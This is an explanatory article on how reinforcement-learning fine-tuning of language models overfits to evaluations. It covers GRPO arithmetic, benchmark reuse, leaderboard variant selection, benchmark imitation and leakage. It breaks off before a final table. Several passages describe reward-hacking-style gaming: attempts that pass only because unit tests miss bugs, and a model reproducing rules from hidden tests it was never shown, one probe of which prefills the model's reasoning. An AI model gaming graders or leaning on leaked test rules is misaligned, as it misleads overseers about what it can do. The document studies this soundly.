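# Overfitting of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to narrow evaluation environments in language models

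## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, evaluations and overfitting

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it for a narrower purpose by further adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways to fine-tune, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers judge the result with tests called evaluations. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers share.

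Overfitting, in this setting, means that a model improves on the tasks and tests its developers picked without improving as much on the work people later give it. Complaints about this are common, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has attributed the gap between test scores and usefulness to developers designing training tasks with the tests in mind. Several different failures can make a model do well on tests but disappoint in use, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

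### The training loop

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a short training cycle. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and attempts the task. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely.

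The grader scores each attempt. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly) or another language model with a marking scheme. An environment consists of the tasks and their tools, observations and grader. Two of Barber and Denain's examples involve no real customer who is affected by the result. One is a copy of a software project with a failing test suite, where the grader reruns the tests after the model has edited the code. The other is an imitation of Airbnb's website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates.

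In mathematical terms the model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the objective in its simplest form. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

where τ is a complete attempt, R(τ) is its reward and E is the average over the attempts that the policy produces. The update raises the log-probability of each action in an attempt, in proportion to the reward that the whole attempt received. In practice the average runs over the tasks in the training environments and no others, and R is whatever the grader returns.

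Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used one when they introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a program checks each answer. They maximised the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y the response, and v is 10 if the program finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy π has drifted from the starting model π₀, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β, the model drifted further from π₀ and its average score across all their tests usually fell. Some runs of their 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics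 problems, compared with 87.6% for the version they released, but those runs tended to do worse on other tests.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on training two large models, prints an objective without the penalty. The report also gives an idea of current scale. Each update uses 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or roughly 25,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million.

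### A worked example of GRPO

A pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one, so the training program needs to compare each reward with a baseline to decide how strongly to reinforce an attempt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets this baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward and is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and instead compares several attempts at the same task with one another. By mid-2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* described GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, which are models that use tools over many steps.

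For each attempt GRPO computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a coding task and two of them pass the tests. Scoring each pass as 1 and each failure as 0 gives a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure, totaling 1.5. Dividing by the number of attempts, as in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on medical images, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Some software divides by seven instead of eight, which changes the figures slightly. Each pass therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, with a cap that discourages large changes.

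Successes get more weight when they are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65; if seven had passed, each would have earned +0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation, and Xiaomi handles it by discarding such groups. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. So even before anyone looks at a benchmark, the useful training tasks are limited to those that a program or marking scheme can grade and that the current model sometimes gets right.

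In the basic version of GRPO, every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage. A pointless detour in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If one of the two passes in the example succeeded only because the unit tests missed a bug, it still gets +1.73, because the grader's score is the only measure of quality in the calculation.

### Training environments, tests and deployment

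Tülu 3 is an old model by now, but its report documents the developers' choices unusually well and shows how the different kinds of data fit together. For RLVR, they used about 30,000 prompts from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, and from a set of instructions with program-checkable constraints modeled on the IFEval benchmark. The GSM8K prompts even included the eight worked examples that precede each question in the standard evaluation.

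A development test is one whose results guide decisions. Lambert and colleagues scored their 8-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps and chose the checkpoint, or saved version, with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval. A development test can shape the released model even if nobody trains on its questions, because developers keep the versions that do well on it.

A held-out test is not used in training or in any such decision. The Tülu team kept a separate suite whose scores they did not examine during development. It included a new test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 constraints that go beyond the 25 in IFEval, which was a development test. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, but the new constraints may simply be harder. An experiment at an earlier stage, in which the model learned from example answers, is more informative. Adding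 one collection of synthetic examples raised the IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 18.0 to 17.6. The gains from later training transferred better, with IFEval rising by another 9.6 points and IFEval-OOD by 6.7. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) later reported that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints.

Whether a test is held out depends on how a developer used it, so one company can hold out a public benchmark that another tries to improve on. A test also stops being held out once somebody uses its score to choose between two versions of a model. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert estimates that a leading laboratory actively tries to improve on about 50 evaluations, and says that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out. Training and evaluation also increasingly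 run on the same environment code.

Evidence from deployment, where real users bring real tasks, is the most relevant but the hardest to score, because a user who wants a bug fixed does not supply a hidden test suite. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. It also recommends monitoring live systems and comparing versions on live traffic, but notes that live monitoring lacks a ground truth for grading.

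### What a train/test split leaves out

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it fits accidents of its training sample, so that it does better on that sample than on new cases from the same source. The usual check is to split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. If nobody used the test part to make choices about the model, the model's score on it is a fair estimate of performance on new cases from that source. The estimate still has random error, which shrinks as the test set grows and is about one percentage point either way with 10,000 items.

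A model trained by reinforcement learning is usually deployed in a different environment from the one it trained in, so good scores on new tasks from the training environment may not carry over to deployment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes testing on held-out tasks from the training environments from testing in held-out environments. In the paper's preliminary experiments, scores in the training environment rose while scores in unseen environments fell.

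Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and its score on BabyAI's test tasks rose from 67.0 to 88.8. The same model's score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. A developer who tested only on BabyAI would have seen a gain of nearly 22 points and no overfitting in the textbook sense, because the model had generalised to test tasks in its training environment. The drop on WebShop is an extreme result. Training in a single environment changed the average score across the other environments by between -3.2 and +6.7 points. Most of these averages were gains, but they were far smaller than the gains in the training environment.

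Splitting one environment's tasks into training and test sets also doesn't test the grader, because the same grader scores both sets. If a certain kind of wrong answer passes the unit tests on the training tasks, it will probably pass them on the test tasks too, and both scores will rise.

### Three gaps between score and value

A lower score on new test data does not by itself show what caused the drop. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two widely used image-recognition benchmarks and found that accuracy on one of them, ImageNet, dropped by 11 to 14%. They separated the effects of developers adapting their models to the old test, systematic differences between the old and new images, and chance. They concluded that the drop came from the new images being slightly harder rather than from adaptation.

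For language models the division needs a further term, because the grader may be wrong about what the work is worth. Let S be the score on the tests that developers used, and A the score on fresh tasks from the same environment. Let B be the score that the same kind of grader would give in deployment settings, and V the real value of the work there, on the same scale: say, the percentage of tasks on which the result is good enough to use. Then

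S − V = (S − A) + (A − B) + (B − V)

The difference S − A is the reuse gap, which grows when developers select for success on particular test items. A − B is the transfer gap, the further loss when tools, instructions and subject matter change. B − V is the proxy gap, which exists because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, applies to this last gap.

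The figures below are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Invented figures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| S: tests that developers used | 60 | 84 |
| A: fresh tasks, same environment | 58 | 80 |
| B: same grader, deployment settings | 50 | 65 |
| V: real value | 45 | 55 |

After training, the headline score overstates real value by 29 points, of which 4 come from reuse, 15 from transfer and 10 from the proxy. These sources need different remedies. For example, writing new test questions would expose only the 4 points from reuse.

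The equation holds for any four numbers, so its usefulness depends on measuring them well, and they get harder to measure from left to right. Testing on fresh tasks costs money but poses no problem in principle, though the tests must be large. With 500 old and 500 new tasks, a 4-point difference at this level could be due to chance. B is often hypothetical because real tasks seldom have an answer key. Measuring V requires human judgement or a record of what happened afterwards. The division of the 29 points also depends on the order of the steps, and could change if the grader were first compared with real value inside the test environment and only then in deployment.

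Any of the gaps can be negative. Anthropic's guide reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software (the program that supplies its tools and instructions), it scored 95%, so the original score had understated what the model could do.

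A gap between score and real value after training also does not prove that training caused it. In the invented table, the score exceeded real value by 15 points before reinforcement learning began, perhaps because deployment was always harder than the evaluation. Training widened the gap by another 14 points. The model overfitted in the sense that its score rose more than its usefulness, but its real value still rose by 10 points, so it was better to use than the model before training.

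## How repeated use of a test inflates its scores

Repeated use of a test can inflate its scores even without any training on the test questions, because developers keep the versions that score highest. In his lecture, Lambert says that developers choose data mixes, training settings and the checkpoint to release based on benchmark scores.

### The best of a hundred checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints with the same true ability: each would answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. The developer tries them all on a test of 500 such questions. Luck moves each score up or down, with a standard error of

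√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores will on average lie 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the winner should get about 75%. On 500 fresh questions it would get about 70% again. The developer would see a 5-point improvement where none exists.

Real checkpoints differ in ability, so picking the highest scorer tends to yield a better model than an average checkpoint, even though its score is inflated. If true abilities vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer of 100 should score about 77% and have a true ability of about 73.5%, which makes its score nearly 4 points too high.

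Independent errors are also unrealistic, because checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain many questions that suit all of them, every score rises together and no checkpoint gains an advantage. Only the luck that differs between checkpoints affects which one wins. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected top score is roughly

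70% + m × (standard error) × √(1 − ρ)

where m depends on the number of checkpoints and is 2.51 for 100.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. At their level of accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.6. The table applies the formula to checkpoints that all have a true ability of 70%.

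| Checkpoints compared | 500 questions, independent errors | 500 questions, correlation 0.6 | 10,000 questions, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.2% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% | 74.2% | 71.5% |

Test size matters more here than the number of checkpoints. Trying ten times as many checkpoints adds about a point of inflation on the 500-question test, while expanding the test to 10,000 questions removes most of the inflation.

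Language models also add noise to test scores, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Lambert reports that when his team reran the same models while developing Olmo 3, a family of open models, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on the science benchmark GPQA and 0.25 points on MATH. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it can't remove the luck of which questions are on the test.

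### Limiting what a score reveals

So far we have assumed that the developer chooses all the checkpoints in advance. In practice, each score influences what the developer tries next, which is called adaptive reuse. In the worst case, this makes the error much larger. With k models fixed in advance and n test questions, the largest error grows roughly as √(log k / n), but an adaptive strategy can raise it to about √(k / n).

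*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning contests, describes an attack that inflates a test score without learning anything about the subject. A contestant repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. The final entry answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept submissions agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance on average, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 4,000 questions and 400 random submissions, the final entry would score about 57%, whereas the best single submission would score about 52%. Both would average 50% on new questions. A developer who combines every change to the data or prompt that happened to raise a score inflates the score in a similar but milder way.

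Reusing a test set can also inflate the score of an ordinary-looking analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The attributes therefore could not predict the labels better than chance. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose the attributes.

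The reusable holdout addresses this inflation by putting an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout test set. For each model, the algorithm compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows, so the analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

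The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this idea from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing individual records. They proved that the number of queries Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as not too many of those queries involve overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set.

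Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method, in which a contest leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most 100 times, however many entries the contestant submits. The contestant therefore learns little about the hidden answers, and the error grows only with (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test examples.

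When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle's nearly exact scores, so the restriction would have hardly affected honest contestants. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows a weakness in the Ladder, which needs a test that grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds.

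Both methods require someone to control access to the test. A laboratory that has downloaded a public benchmark can check its exact score, and every individual answer, as often as it likes.

### Evidence from image recognition and Kaggle

By 2019 researchers had been reusing the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image tests for almost ten years, so these were good tests for checking whether reuse had inflated scores, as theory says it can. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took new images from the same sources, and for ImageNet they used only photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. Two graduate students labelled the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images in place of the original paid labellers, and crowd workers checked the 10,000 new ImageNet images under the original instructions. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower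 on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

The pattern across models suggests that reuse was not the main cause. Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas reuse would have hurt them most because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old tests. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new test for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

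The choice of images had a much larger effect. Recht and colleagues recorded how many crowd workers agreed that each image matched its label. Accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the images with the highest agreement, and 12 points lower when they tried to match the original test's agreement rates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in this matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Correcting it left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Some of that remainder could still be overfitting, since Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design would miss a loss that affected all models equally.

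Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner measurement because the site usually splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the contest, and a private part that decides the winner. The two parts differ only by chance, so a systematic drop from public to private scores is a direct estimate of the reuse gap. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

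Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together almost one for one, even though some contests had tens of thousands of submissions. They also checked the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four largest contests, the gaps between public and private scores in this group were at most about 1 point. Statistical tests did find more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so the effect was probably real in some contests but small.

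The exceptions usually had faulty splits or very small tests. One contest had a public test of 90 examples, and another took about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. This is consistent with the selection arithmetic, because at that size chance raises the top score among 100 equally accurate models by only about 1 point.

### Why rankings survived when scores fell

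A harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Raising μ lowers the accuracy of every classifier, but the one with more skill still comes out ahead.

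A test can also measure the difference between two similar models more precisely than it can measure either model's score. On the 500-question test, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 2.9 points if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because much of the error is then shared and cancels out.

Researchers' habits may also have protected ImageNet. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues could not tell whether this habit or the similarity of the models mattered more. ImageNet's size certainly helped. Mania and colleagues calculate that if the models are fixed in advance, its 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 of them with a 95% chance that every score is within one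 percentage point of its true value.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder, reusable-holdout and Kaggle papers, considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

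### What changes with language models

The ImageNot result compares model designs trained on the same data. Language-model developers choose their own training data and rarely disclose it in full, so a higher rank may come from a better method, from training tasks that resemble the test, or from leaked test questions. The image results therefore give only limited reassurance about language models.

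Selecting checkpoints by their average score across many tests can be fairly harmless. If each of the 50 or so evaluations in Lambert's estimate had 500 questions and independent errors, choosing the best of 100 equally good checkpoints would inflate the average by only 0.7 points. The risk is larger when a company publishes only its most flattering results or selects heavily on one influential test.

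Repeated submissions can inflate a company's scores on Chatbot Arena, even though new prompts arrive constantly and there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. These ratings have random error, so if a company submits several variants and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will tend to be too high.

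Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let a few companies test multiple variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, but they also ran a direct experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059.

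The margin of error for the identical copies was about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. If that is the usual 95% margin, the top scorer among 27 identical models would land about 20 points above its true rating by luck alone. Meta's variants presumably differed, which would have given it a wider range of scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest bigger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. They also could not see the private variants' final scores, so their study shows that Meta had the opportunity to inflate Llama 4's rating but not how much it did so. The Arena also did not guarantee that the model on its public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

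Even rankings lose much of their value once the leading models are nearly tied. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to separate reliably. Their measure counts more scores as tied because it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. But small leads are suspect on any measure, and as a rule of thumb Lambert treats a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores as noise.

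Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". According to daily.dev's summary of his book's preface, the problems he sees with language models include unknown training data and the difficulty of combining many tests into one ranking. Suppose three tests rank models A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No overall ranking agrees with all three majorities, so the winner depends on how much weight each test gets, and a company that picks its own headline tests can choose weights that favour its model.

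## Training environments modelled on the tests

Developers can use a benchmark to choose which finished checkpoint to release. Using it to guide what the model trains on influences the released model more strongly, because this changes the model itself.

Sutskever made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models that pass very hard tests still fail at simple work. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

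Sutskever said that developers did not have to think much about which data to use in pretraining, because they used all of it, but that they have to choose in reinforcement learning. He had heard that every company has teams that produce new environments and add them to the training mix. Those teams could build an enormous variety of environments. They want the model to look good at release, so they ask what training would help with the evaluations. Sutskever thought developers did this inadvertently.

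The argument also assumes that models generalise poorly from their training environments. Otherwise practice on test-like tasks would improve the model's other work too, and scores would not overstate its usefulness. Sutskever illustrated the point with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

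A student who does very well after 100 hours probably had more talent to begin with, so that student's better career does not show that the extra 9,900 hours harmed the other student. For a model, the relevant comparison is with the same model before the extra training.

Sutskever's other explanation, which he called the more whimsical one, was that reinforcement learning may itself make models too single-minded to do some basic things. If the choice of environments causes the failures, a developer who ignored the benchmarks and sampled environments broadly from real work should get a more reliable model, whereas if reinforcement learning narrows a model's focus whatever the tasks, that developer would see much the same failures.

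Patel replied that the real reward hackers were the human researchers, meaning those who aim at evaluations instead of useful models. The term usually describes a model that gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Patel saw two possible remedies, which were to widen the range of environments or to look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in others.

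This was all conjecture. Sutskever said only that the choice of environments "could explain a lot of what's going on" and offered no measurements.

### Imitated tests and leaked tests

Some developers model training material on benchmarks. The Tülu 3 team did so openly with IFEval, and commercial suppliers build on benchmarks too. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents 50 tasks based on the premise of ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark. In these tasks, an agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write source code that behaves the same way. Vetto offers its set as a fairer version of the benchmark, but also recommends such tasks for RLVR, because their many automatic checks can reward partial progress.

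Neither case shows a laboratory commissioning environments to raise its score on a named benchmark, which would support Sutskever most directly. Imitating a test in training is also not necessarily bad. Rebuilding a program from its behaviour requires an agent to form and test hypotheses over many hours, and practice at that could well help with other work.

Benchmark-targeted optimisation, often called "benchmaxxing", is training on material made to resemble a benchmark but without its test items. In test leakage, the benchmark's own questions, answers or hidden tests enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, treats high scores that do not carry over to altered or new versions of the tasks as signs of targeted optimisation, and exact reproduction of test material that is absent from the model's input as the sign of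 leakage.

A fall in score on altered tasks is compatible with both explanations, since a model that had memorised leaked answers would also do worse when the questions changed. Exact reproduction of test material points much more specifically to leakage. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one task from that coding benchmark, produced the task's text and reference solution. But a model can train on a question without ever reciting it, so a failure to recite is only weak evidence against leakage. Leakage can also be unintentional, because public test material can end up in data that developers collect from the web.

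### Training on the test questions

A developer who wants a high score may have little need for leaked questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used GRPO to train copies of the same model on different parts of a benchmark. One copy trained on the official training questions. Another, which they call the oracle, trained on the test questions. They then scored both on the test questions and calculated the oracle performance gap:

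OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. DeepScaler contains mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
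| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions themselves raised scores by less than half a point more than training on similar questions. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another training algorithm, with Llama-3-8B and on three further benchmarks outside mathematics. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on a random half of MATH500, a 500-question sample of MATH, scored almost exactly the same on both halves.

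Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks have become uninformative. If training on the test gives a model no advantage, the score no longer separates methods that generalise from those that only fit their training questions.

However, successful training would also produce a small gap, because a model that had fully learned the skill behind MATH would gain nothing from seeing the test questions in advance. A small gap therefore indicates that a benchmark is no longer much use for comparing training methods, but it does not show whether the models generalise beyond that benchmark.

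The training method may also explain part of the result. A right-or-wrong reward is a poor way to make a model memorise answers, because the model is never shown the correct ones. In these experiments it made five attempts at each question, and under GRPO a question it failed all five times contributed no reward signal. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the test questions could leave a much larger gap.

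Chen and colleagues did try imitation, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and the gap on MATH was 35%. But the model's score fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions, and to 64.2% even after training on the test questions. These supervised runs are therefore a weak basis for comparing how the two methods generalise.

Chen and colleagues ran three stress tests that revealed some differences hidden by the similar averages. In one, they trained five models on MATH problems, each at a single level of difficulty. The five had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on both.

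For another stress test, they trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five sets that were progressively less similar. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5 on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth, and lost 2.5 on the least similar. A 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the most similar set to a loss of 3.75 on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models' results as similarity fell is more convincing than the losses on the least similar set.

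The last test replaced a standard mathematical rule with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. The larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. In the order-of-operations example, it applied the usual rule instead of the new one. The comparison covers only models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show that the training caused this weakness.

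### Altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies a similar idea to coding agents. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

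*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison for two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. According to the paper, these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points suggest that the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

The altered tasks may be harder, and the replication did not control for that. Suppose each alteration adds one requirement, which either model meets 82% of the time regardless of how it does on the rest of the task. DeepSeek's expected score would be 0.82 × 75.8 = 62.2%, and Kimi's would be 0.82 × 83.8 = 68.7%. Both are within a point of the measured results, so a uniform increase in difficulty could explain the two drops without any overfitting. Overfitting is still possible, because both models could have trained on similar imitations of DeepSWE.

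There is some reason to expect an extra requirement to reduce performance this much. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) analyses 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks that a model made before it received additional reinforcement learning. Most came close to passing, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. The model repeatedly built most of a feature but left out a required constraint. An agent that often fails by missing a single constraint will fail more often if it has another to satisfy.

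Faulty tests are another possibility. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If the MaxxBench edits introduced new faults, those faults would lower the scores of all models, including any that had never trained on similar tasks.

A model that finished training before DeepSWE existed would be a useful control, because it could not have trained on imitations of the benchmark. If it kept a much larger share of its score on the altered tasks, difficulty alone could not explain the other models' drops. Human programmers' success rates on both versions would also help. Without such a control, the drops show that high scores on DeepSWE are fragile, but they don't show the cause.

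Reinforcement learning on tasks built for training can also improve results on more than one benchmark. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, the trained model solved tasks from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon that it had failed before training. It also took fewer steps, and the median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. Gains on three benchmarks are hard to explain as overfitting to a single test, although all three test agents on fairly similar technical work.

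### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research examined Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks in a command-line environment and hidden tests grade the result. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which summarises their November 2026 report, the model cited a rule from the hidden tests as though the task had stated it in 23.3% of its attempts. The previous version, Kimi K3, did this in none of its attempts.

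Schaeffer and Räuker then edited task files to contradict such rules, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old ones. This is stronger evidence of overfitting than a drop in score, because a harder task also leads to more mistakes, but there is no reason for those mistakes to match a rule the model had no access to.

The contrast with K3 points to fine-tuning as the source. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, according to Moonshot, the new model received substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of task domains.

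The Xinxu AI and GAIR researchers repeated the probes on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. In one setting, the model solved the task normally. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to lead it to list its instructions. An automatic judge then looked for rules that were in the hidden tests but not in anything the model had been given. The table shows the number of tasks on which the judge found at least one such rule.

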